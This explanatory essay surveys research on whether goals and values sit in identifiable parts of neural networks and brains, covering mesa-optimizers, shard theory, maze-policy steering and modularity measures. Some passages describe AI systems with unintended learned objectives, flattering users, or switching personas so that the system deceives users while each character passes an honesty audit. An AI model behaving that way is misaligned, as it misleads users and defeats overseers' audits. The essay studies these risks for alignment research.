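In their view, everyday psychology assumes "propositional modularity", meaning that beliefs and desires are separate states, each of which has a meaning and can cause behaviour. This concerns single beliefs and desires, whereas Fodor's modularity concerns whole systems such as vision. For example, someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and remember everything else. Or suppose a woman wants to send some e-mail and also to talk to her research assistant, and can do both at her office. If she goes there, it makes sense to ask which desire took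 her, and it may have been only one of them.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to classify 16 statements as true or false, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two statements that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

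They then trained a second network on the same statements plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new belief. Each weight contributed to the judgments about many statements. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it senseless to ask whether the network had used its belief about dogs' fur on a given occasion. If human memory worked like this, they concluded, there would be no such things as beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether it does, but they thought the argument applied equally to desires. In such a mind, nobody could remove Alice's wish to send e-mail and leave her other wishes alone, because the wish wouldn't be a separate thing.

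The comparison is weaker than it looks. Networks usually begin training with random weights, so two networks trained on the same 16 statements would probably also have differed in many places. A more informative test would have been to teach the first network about fish eggs and see how small a change was enough.

Critics also suggested that the network might store its beliefs separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory but can still delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to the critics to show that one was likely to exist.

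Other critics looked for beliefs in the activity of the four middle units, which forms a distinct pattern for each statement. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such a pattern lasts only while the network is considering the statement, whereas people believe that kangaroos are marsupials even while thinking about something else. Values persist in the same way. An honest person is still honest when asleep, so a pattern of activity could at most be the exercise of honesty. A lasting value would have to be in the weights, perhaps as a disposition to produce that pattern when needed. Ramsey and colleagues objected that such dispositions can't operate separately in their network, because the same weights produce all of them.

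Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that a belief may still have effects even if no separate piece of the network represents it. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the disease, even though its complicated chemical structure may be of no special interest to a chemist. Similarly, a belief could be one thing to a psychologist and a scattered collection of weights to an engineer. Egan also notes that a person can't forget only one thing, because somebody who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something. So an edit to a person's honesty shouldn't count as having side effects merely because she also stops caring about honest advertising.

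Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel built a counterexample to the argument that distributed representations can't be separated. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* presents a network in which, they argue, representations can share the same units and connections without all being active together. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in their network. A defender of the original argument can reply that whatever is separable in such a network isn't truly distributed. But this reply makes "distributed" mean something close to "inseparable", which leaves open whether any particular network is distributed. A value spread over many weights may still be separable, just as the bass can be separated from the rest of a sound recording.

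### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about finding beliefs and desires in neural networks. He proposes that researchers try to build a thought logger, which would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes as they arose. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of winning, then the goal of making that move.

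Such a log would need more than a list of active concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake happening may believe one has happened or be trying to cause one.

Chalmers connects this project with the older philosophical project of radical interpretation. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis replied a year later with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the stranger, Karl. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to Davidson's interpreter, who would need assumptions about how rational people are. It doesn't apply directly to Lewis's interpreter, who can also look at how Karl's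 brain produces the behaviour. Lewis didn't think anybody could carry out his task, since nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers can record nearly every computational fact about an artificial network.

They still have to interpret those facts. Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. The first concerns the information the state carries. A state that reliably occurs when cats are around probably represents cats. The second concerns how the system uses the state. If strengthening the state makes the system seek out cats, that is also evidence that the state represents cats.

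The information principle works better for beliefs than for goals. Researchers who trained a network to play the board game Othello could find out how it represented the board because they could check their probes against the actual positions of the pieces. Nobody has a similar record of what a language model wants. Other methods have the same problem. One study of an Anthropic model identified a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that the feature may not represent the concept of sycophancy, since one can flatter people without having the concept. It might instead represent a goal of flattering the user, or just indicate that the model is flattering someone.

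The use principle suits goals better, because a system's goals show in what it does. But an interpreter who knows neither the beliefs nor the goals can explain the same behaviour with different combinations of the two, as with Omar. The two principles may therefore work best together. An interpreter could use information to identify some of the beliefs, then hold those fixed and infer the goals from the system's behaviour. The interpreter could then no longer choose whatever beliefs fit a favourite theory of the goals, though some ambiguity would remain because the system might plan badly.

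Attempts to edit beliefs give some idea of what an interpreter might find. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers altered one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. That is more separation than Ramsey and colleagues found in their small network. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit affected more than one sentence without being as general as a change of belief.

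A complete thought log wouldn't prove that goals have their own parts, either. Chalmers thinks a system can have beliefs and desires even if its design isn't organised around them. "Be honest" could appear on its own line in the log even if no small part of the network was responsible for it. The log would then pass the reading test but not necessarily the test for side effects.

### Three thermostats

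Chalmers allows that even a thermostat has a simple kind of goal. Thermostats are simple enough that we can use them to see how much of these arguments still holds when someone can inspect the mechanism. Suppose three thermostats each keep a room at 70 degrees.

One thermostat has an accurate sensor and a dial set to 70. A second has no dial, only a long list of temperatures, each marked "heating on" or "heating off." They behave identically, but neither Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem nor the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation implies that they are built alike. Turning the dial changes the first thermostat's goal, while changing the second's requires rewriting every line between the old temperature and the new one. One can find out whether a mind is more like the first or the second only by examining its mechanism.

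The third thermostat has a dial set to 65 and a sensor that reads five degrees too low. It also keeps the room at 70, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it has a true belief about the temperature and a goal of 70, or a false belief and a goal of 65. Suppose the same sensor also controls a wall display and a frost alarm. The display will show 65 when the room is at 70, and the alarm will go off five degrees too early. The mistake is then clearly in the sensor, because it affects things that don't depend on the dial. If the sensor were connected only to the heating switch, an engineer could relabel its readings and the dial together without changing how the device works. Whether the thermostat had a false belief or an unusual goal would then be largely a matter of labelling.

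## Which accounts of advanced AI put its goals in one place?

Researchers disagree about whether a highly capable AI would have its goals in one place or spread throughout the system. Most argue from how training works or from neuroscience, and experiments have tested only a few of their predictions.

### A goal inside a learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the account closest to Shannon's chess program. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues think training could also produce a network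 that does its own searching, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and nobody would have written that network's objective. If every door in the training mazes happened to be red, a network rewarded for reaching doors might learn to search for red things instead.

Their main reason for expecting this is that the world is varied. Suppose that training has P units of effort to spend, and that the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour. Training can spend f(x) units on building a network that applies x units of its own effort to whatever situation it is in. The effort that goes into each situation is then

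(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 units of optimization power, and giving a network x units of search in every situation uses 10x of them. The rest is divided equally among the kinds of situation the network faces. With 5 kinds, a network that does no searching gets 200 units for each, while one that searches as much as possible (x = 100) gets only 100. With 20 kinds, the first network gets 50 and the second still gets 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They also argue that training favours compact solutions, and a method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

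Other factors make training less likely to produce search. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, need only simple rules. Search takes time to run, so a demand for quick answers favours stored rules of thumb. Training also changes weights in small steps, and may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

Even if the theory is right, the objective might not be in a small part of the network. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a small agent inside it. The theory implies that the objective is distinct from the search that uses it, but both could be spread over many weights. It would count against the theory if a network had to relearn its skills whenever somebody changed what it pursued. But this test needs a clear idea of what to look for, and *Searching for Search* says that "we don't even know what 'search' is"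 beyond the textbook examples.

Some networks seem to look ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the search procedure that normally runs on top of it. In puzzles with one clear line of play, a probe could use the network's activations to predict, with 92 per cent accuracy, the move the network would make after the opponent's reply. Disrupting the activations on that later move's square also made the network worse at choosing its current move. This is good evidence of learned look-ahead, but look-ahead doesn't require a separate objective, and Jenner and colleagues did not find one.

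### Pointing the search at something else

If an AI did have a separate objective, its developers might be able to give it a different one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed this in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and a search process that can work towards any goal. Researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth admits that somebody would still have to choose the right target, and that he wouldn't rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

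In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth points to people as evidence that general-purpose search is possible. One man he knows found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates, all within a couple of years, and he can't have had a separate faculty for each task.

Critics of Wentworth's proposal replied that powerful systems rely on shortcuts that suit only one goal. If Stockfish were retargeted to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its search would still run, but its heuristics for choosing promising moves and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to an exit, ignoring walls, is a useful guide to which way to go,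 whichever exit is the goal. Both points are sound, so how much skill would survive retargeting depends on how much of it consists of shortcuts that work for many goals. An AI trained on many different tasks would probably have more of these than Stockfish does.

Another exchange in the same discussion is more relevant to where values are located. A search that accepts any goal has no values of its own. A man who wants to visit his mother uses it to find a train, then his wallet, then to remember where he last wore his coat. If any of these searches were retargeted, he would still want to visit his mother. Wentworth agreed that one would have to retarget the "outermost call", the search that all the others serve. His critic doubted that anyone could do this to an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be "something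 quite different from a human", because most people spend little of their time pursuing any single goal.

### Does there have to be a fixed goal?

Much writing about AI risk assumes that an advanced AI will have one final goal, which never changes from within and which all its other abilities serve. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist called such a system a "wrapper-mind", because the goal is wrapped around the rest, and saw little reason to think that capable systems must be built this way. People are the most capable agents we know of, and they use their intelligence to reconsider their goals as well as to pursue them. A lawyer may think about her work for a month and decide that she no longer wants to be a partner, but no amount of thinking could change a wrapper-mind's final goal.

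A defender could say that the lawyer always had a deeper goal, such as living well, and had only discovered that partnership didn't serve it. This is hard to refute because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, some goal will fit whatever she does. But a goal that vague would be of little use to someone hoping to find and edit it.

Training may also spread an AI's goals beyond the part meant to hold them. A delivery robot might have a world model, a planner and an objective, all trained together to deliver parcels quickly. Neither a hedgehog nor a paper bag slows the robot down, so the world model may come to represent them the same way. The planner may stop considering routes that have usually been slow. If an engineer later replaced the objective with one that also protected animals, the rest of the robot couldn't tell where the animals were. Its world model and planner would still reflect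 the old preference for speed.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who also works on theories of the brain, adds that keeping the parts separate takes extra computation, because a planner that can serve any goal has to work out each time what a specialized system learned once. Many networks trained by reward therefore learn directly what to do, and do badly when the reward changes. This argument is weaker for language models, which learn about nearly everything by predicting text before anyone trains them to be helpful, so their knowledge is less likely to be specialized for one goal.

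### Many small influences

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that values consist of many distinct influences on decisions, which they called shards, rather than a single objective. Their shard theory was first of all about people. When a baby finds the taste of juice rewarding, her brain strengthens whatever had just led her to the juice. At first, the resulting shard may only make her tend to grab a carton within reach. Later, it can use her growing knowledge and send her to the kitchen where she last saw the carton. A shard is most active in situations like those that created it, and a person's decisions depend on which shards are active and how strong each one is.

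If shard theory is right about AI, researchers might find many of a system's values one at a time, but they wouldn't find them all in one place. An honesty shard that formed while a model was answering medical questions might stay inactive while the model was selling insurance. If a system made the same trade-offs everywhere, including in settings unlike any in its training, that would count against the theory. But a defender could reply that the system's shards had become consistent with one another, so shard theory makes firmer predictions about simple systems than about sophisticated ones.

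### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals in a network simple enough to study in detail, with 3.5 million weights. Another group had trained it to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

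The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances, the researchers could predict whether it would do so with 82.4 per cent accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for path length. They concluded that the network had at least two goals, and that seeing cheese nearby activated one of them. Shard theory predicts this result. However, a search that used Wentworth's straight-line shortcut might show the same bias, and predictions based on the three distances were wrong more than a sixth of the time.

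About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw the activity move when the cheese moved. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

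When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to 5.5, the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, that the mouse would take the direct path to the target. In small mazes it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3 per cent of the time.

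The edits failed in informative ways:

- They worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner.
- Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers hadn't found.
- Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese, made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it made no difference.
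- Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away.

It is also doubtful that the 11 channels contain a goal, because they may instead contain the network's information about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Changing this information could redirect the mouse without changing its goal. The channels do well on the reading test and fairly well on the change test for behaviour, but the experiment didn't show a change in the mouse's goal. The edits also lasted only while the researchers kept applying them, so the experiment didn't test durability.

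### Three keys and a gem

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examined a network with several goals. The network played a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. With all the locks removed, the network could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. It seems to have learned a routine as much as a goal.

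In this network, the same channels responded to every target, including the blue key and the green key, but at different strengths. A probe on one layer could still identify the current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy. In one layer, adding 4.8 to every activation made the network go for the green key first in 94 per cent of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52 per cent. The network was hardest to redirect to the gem. The best method worked in 50 per cent of trials when applied to the first layer, but in only 3 per cent when applied to a later one.

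The researchers think the large negative activations mark the parts of the maze the network has yet to visit. When they set the activations for three arms of a maze to zero, the network always went to the fourth. It avoided the three arms whatever they contained, which suggests that this edit changed where the network would go but not its goal. Most of the results come from one small network at one point in its training, and adding a constant to every activation may work in a way the network never uses on its own.

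The two studies suggest that a network may have separate channels for a goal when there is one object to find, and reuse the same channels when there are several. If that holds more widely, an assistant with dozens of values would be more like the second network. Neither study found a part that only held a goal.

### Lessons from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, divides it into two parts. The larger, about 96 per cent of its volume, starts with almost no useful content and learns nearly everything. The smaller, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "steering subsystem" that genes largely specify. It produces hunger, pain and the beginnings of social feeling, and its signals train the larger part. As Byrnes would expect, the hunger cells that made well-fed mice eat are in the smaller part.

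Byrnes doesn't think that all of a person's values are there, though. The hypothalamus has no cells that represent a mortgage, for example. A woman who longs to pay hers off has learned the concept of being free of debt and has learned to find it appealing. Her desire depends on both the concept and its appeal, and both are in the part of the brain that learns. In 2023 Byrnes outlined how one might use this in an AI with a similar design, by finding the activity that accompanies a concept such as human flourishing and manually setting its appeal very high. He called this a plan for "mediocre alignment". One problem is that the AI might think of new plans that stretched the concept beyond anything it had learned from. His general account would be wrong if the cortex contains detailed, inborn machinery for particular subjects, as Cosmides and Tooby believed.

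Jacob Cannell attacked Cosmides and Tooby directly in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He argues that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits are innate, because the genome has too little room to specify much more. The main visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, but genes can build it by repeating a simple pattern. Cannell cites the rewired ferrets, and also blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and process the echoes largely in cortex that normally serves vision. He acknowledges that the same areas do the same jobs in nearly every brain, which seems to favour evolved modules, but he argues that these modules, though real, are learned.

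In Cannell's account, the reward system, including the amygdala, is what resembles a built-in objective, and the skills and concepts that serve it come from experience. It is hard to say what would refute this. He argues that finding things a brain can't learn wouldn't be enough, because a slow computer is still a general-purpose computer, and that biases may only show what people haven't had time to learn. The strongest evidence against his account would be a complicated mental skill that appeared in full without any relevant experience.

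Millidge goes further than either of them in treating values as learned rather than innate. He thinks human values are mostly concepts, such as justice or loyalty, in a web of associations that people learn largely through language and that is only loosely tied to basic drives. This would explain why people can change their values after reading a book or joining a new community, and why many of their values conflict. If he is right, a language model trained on human writing would learn much the same web, and researchers would find its values in its knowledge rather than in a separate objective.

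Con artists are a problem for this view because they have learned the same web of concepts as everyone else and know what loyalty is. Something else must determine which concepts move a person to act. Millidge attributes this to rewards, imitation and a habit of steering oneself with words. Studying patients with severe aphasia could provide a test. If they still care about fairness and loyalty as much as before, people may acquire these values through language but don't need language to keep them.

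### The assistant as a character

All of these theories were designed for people or for AI in general. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one for today's assistants. A language model first learns to predict text. If a story is about a man who gives a rival a lukewarm reference, representing what the man wants helps the model predict what comes next. The model therefore learns to portray a huge range of characters, or personas. Further training refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formal version of the theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. It strengthens the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give the answer in the example and weakens the others.

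Marks and colleagues expect this because reusing old machinery is easier than building new machinery. Bats, whales and humans all have versions of the same forelimb bones because evolution adapted existing bones. Likewise, a model that can already portray goal-directed people has little need to develop goals of its own. Such reuse isn't inevitable, since networks trained from scratch by trial and error have learned to play Go very well without any characters to copy.

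If the theory is right, a model's values belong to its character, and a fairly small change could select that character from those the model already represents. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tries to map this space of characters from a model's activations. But swapping one character for another would change a whole set of traits, so the values could be easy to find together but hard to change separately. They also might not form a coherent set. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that the Assistant may then value things nobody intended.

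The Assistant may not be the only source of a model's goals. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. At one extreme, the model resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, a simple mechanism might switch characters in a way that serves some goal. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be true, so an auditor who checked each character for dishonesty would find nothing wrong, even though the system as a whole deceives its users.

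One experiment shows that the model's preferences can affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, a message in which a user promised to flip a coin to choose the model's next task. The task would be a pleasant problem about dice if the coin landed heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its assistant training usually gave each outcome about an even chance. The researchers don't think the result settles whether the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences or the Assistant's traits leak into other characters.

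The evidence against the theory would be stronger if a model consistently pursued a goal that no plausible character would have. Odd behaviour alone is not enough, since Marks and colleagues can attribute it to the model playing its character badly, much as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic will write a mathematician who makes mistakes. They expect that much heavier training after the prediction stage could give models more goals that don't come from characters, though they hadn't noticed the theory becoming less useful as such training grew in 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises the separate worry that even a character with good values now may not develop as a good person would if it became superintelligent, because a model doesn't learn and grow as people do.

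## Do trained neural networks divide into separate parts?

Trained neural networks divide into parts to some extent, even when nobody designs them that way. For example, researchers can damage a language model's grammar and leave its arithmetic nearly intact. Researchers know much more about how networks organise skills and knowledge than about how networks organise goals, partly because it is easy to check whether a model got a sum right.

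### Why would a learning system develop parts?

Systems made of stable parts are quicker to build. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who assemble watches from 1,000 pieces and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora makes stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is assembling.

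If the chance of an interruption is p for each piece, the average number of pieces a watchmaker has to add to finish a unit of n pieces is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ p

With p at 0.01, Hora needs about 10.6 additions for each of his 111 units, or roughly 1,170 per watch, while Tempus needs about 2.3 million. By this calculation Tempus is about 2,000 times slower. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000. He concluded that most complex systems in nature are hierarchies of parts because only hierarchies have had time to evolve.

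Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside them. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Within hours, the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature, regardless of the temperature in other rooms. Over several days, the rooms affect one another too, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how those temperatures will change. If a neural network were like this, we could study its arithmetic without tracking every neuron involved in grammar.

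Tempus's problem hardly arises in gradient training, the standard way to train a neural network. Training starts with a complete network and repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce its errors, so there is no partly built network to fall apart.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested that separate parts evolve when goals keep changing but share subproblems. They simulated the evolution of small networks that looked at a grid of eight pixels. The goal alternated between detecting whether both the left and right sides contained a pattern and detecting whether at least one did. The networks evolved one part for each side and a small final part that combined the results. Only the final part had to change when the goal did. With a fixed goal, the networks didn't divide into separate parts. Researchers who later tried to reproduce the neural-network experiment, with some simplifications,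 got undivided networks whether the goal changed or not. One possible reason is that repeating the same two goals lets evolution find an undivided network that happens to switch easily between them.

Language models face a weaker form of this pressure. Their training text moves between chemistry, gossip and computer code, which all require some of the same skills. But each adjustment to the model usually averages over many texts, so the overall goal stays the same. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) suggests that the 2005 result may still explain why networks trained on several tasks tend to develop modules.

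A brain also has to grow its connections and supply them with energy. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks on a similar eight-pixel task with a single, unchanging goal. In some runs they selected only for performance, and in others they also selected for less wiring. After 25,000 generations, 56 per cent of the runs that selected for less wiring had separate modules for left and right, compared with none of the others. When the researchers then changed "and" to "or" in the goal, the networks selected for less wiring typically adapted in 3 generations, and the others in 65. Many tangled networks also performed perfectly, so selecting for performance alone did little to favour modules.

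Gradient training usually has no such penalty. Many developers use weight decay, which penalises the square of each weight, but this can favour spreading work across more connections. One connection of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two connections of strength 0.5 that together do the same job incur a total of 0.5. The way weights change may matter too. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013), Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues found that mutations which add random numbers to connections produce modules only in special situations. Gradient training also adds to and subtracts from weights, although its changes aren't random.

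Gradient training clearly does involve one such pressure, interference. If the same neurons handle physics and grammar, an adjustment that improves the physics may make the grammar worse. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) propose that this pressure is enough to produce modules. They add that a model reading a detective novel may have to think about motives, bullets and sentence structure at once, and that mixing these up would corrupt all of them. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the amount of interference.

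Researchers can also add pressures that ordinary training lacks. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), an increasing penalty on connections split networks that had learned to navigate into modules for the two directions of movement. When the penalty grew too large, the networks' performance collapsed. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose units were arranged on a simulated sheet of brain tissue and trained with this layout taken into account. The model developed a selective region for language, a less selective one for difficult mathematics, and an only slightly selective one for thinking about other minds.

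### How can you measure modularity?

The usual measure in biology is a score called Q. It treats a network as dots joined by lines and divides the dots into groups. Let L be the total number of lines, L_g the number inside group g, and d_g the number of line ends attached to that group's dots. Then

Q = the sum, over all groups, of L_g ÷ L − (d_g ÷ 2L)²

The first term is the share of lines that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected there if the same line ends were joined at random. Researchers look for the division that gives the highest Q. For example, if two groups of four dots each contain all six possible lines, and a single line joins the groups, Q is 2 × (6/13 − 1/4), or about 0.42. Clune and colleagues used a version of this measure, and their networks typically scored 0.42 with a penalty on wiring and 0.18 without one.

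Calculating Q for a neural network requires choosing how to measure the link between two neurons. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes using either the size of each weight or the squared correlation between the two neurons' activity. Both methods ignore whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other, so two strong connections that always cancel out would look like a close link. In a common type of network, multiplying all the weights leading into a neuron by ten and dividing all those leading out by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged, but it can change a Q based on the size of the weights.

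Q is even harder to apply to a language model, because the running list of activations connects nearly every part to nearly every other part. Even if a network divides neatly into groups, Q doesn't show what each group does.

### Clusters, masks and a sum learned twice

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a related measure. They divided networks into 12 clusters and calculated the share of each cluster's connection strength that led outside it. In small networks for recognising handwritten digits, this share averaged about 86 per cent before training. It usually fell with training, so the clusters became more distinct.

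A few very strong weights can produce clusters by accident, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large image-recognition networks were reliably more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies, but some smaller networks were not. Weight decay often made simple networks less clustered relative to their shuffled copies, as one might expect if it spreads work across the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made them more clustered.

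Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters reflect separate computations by training networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images showed the same kind of object. In the other, the images were unrelated and the network had to combine their labels, so it would be useful to process them separately. The second version produced more clustering relative to shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. This is some evidence that clusters come from separate computations, though the researchers did not show what any cluster computed.

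In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for the weights a trained network needs for a particular task. They froze the network and learned an on-off switch for every weight, with a penalty for each one left on, then took the weights that stayed on as the ones the task needed. In a network that could add and multiply two-digit numbers, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle, so the network had partly separated them.

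They also trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, rather than learning one procedure and using it twice, as an engineer would. When the researchers removed every weight that one network needed for the first sum, it got only 2 per cent of the first sums right but nearly all of the second. A network can therefore be highly modular without having one module for each skill. Anyone who disabled the first adder and tested only the first sum would wrongly conclude that the network could no longer add.

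### Grammar, sums and other minds in language models

Recent studies of language models borrow methods from neuroscience. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) identified language-selective units in 18 models by comparing activity on sentences with activity on lists of made-up words. Disabling these units harmed performance on language tasks much more than disabling the same number of other units. The researchers had mixed results when they looked for units specialized for reasoning.

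Some language tasks clearly share parts of a network. In English, verbs have to agree with their subjects ("the keys are"), and words like "this" and "these" have to agree with their nouns. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that models use the same units for different kinds of agreement.

Other researchers compare circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found circuits in each of five models for five tasks about the form of language and five that required reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for the two kinds of task overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different tasks about form. This suggests that the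 models have many small specialized circuits rather than a single module for language.

But circuits can differ in their connections and still do similar work. Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They let the circuit process the real question, and gave the rest of the model activity from an altered question with a different answer. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's normal performance survives:

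faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on the altered question) ÷ (normal score − score on the altered question)

A circuit scores 1 if it does the task alone and 0 if it contributes nothing. Language circuits scored higher on other language tasks than on reasoning tasks. So language and reasoning were divided, though this was not obvious from the overlap.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested whether arithmetic and grammar use different circuits only because arithmetic problems contain numbers and grammar problems don't. In the five models they studied, the circuits depended more on the task than on the symbols. Working out "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" used similar circuits, though the two expressions have no symbols in common. Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, without calculating anything, used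 a different circuit from working out the answer. Deciding which part of an expression to calculate first and deciding which words in a short sentence belong together also used largely separate circuits, even though they are similar puzzles about structure.

Han and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 46 tasks in six models. They divided the tasks among language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, because different networks in the human brain support them. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They then selected the top-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task.

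The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. When the researchers replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with activity from the altered problem, accuracy fell much more on tasks in the same domain:

| Domain of the neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
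| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

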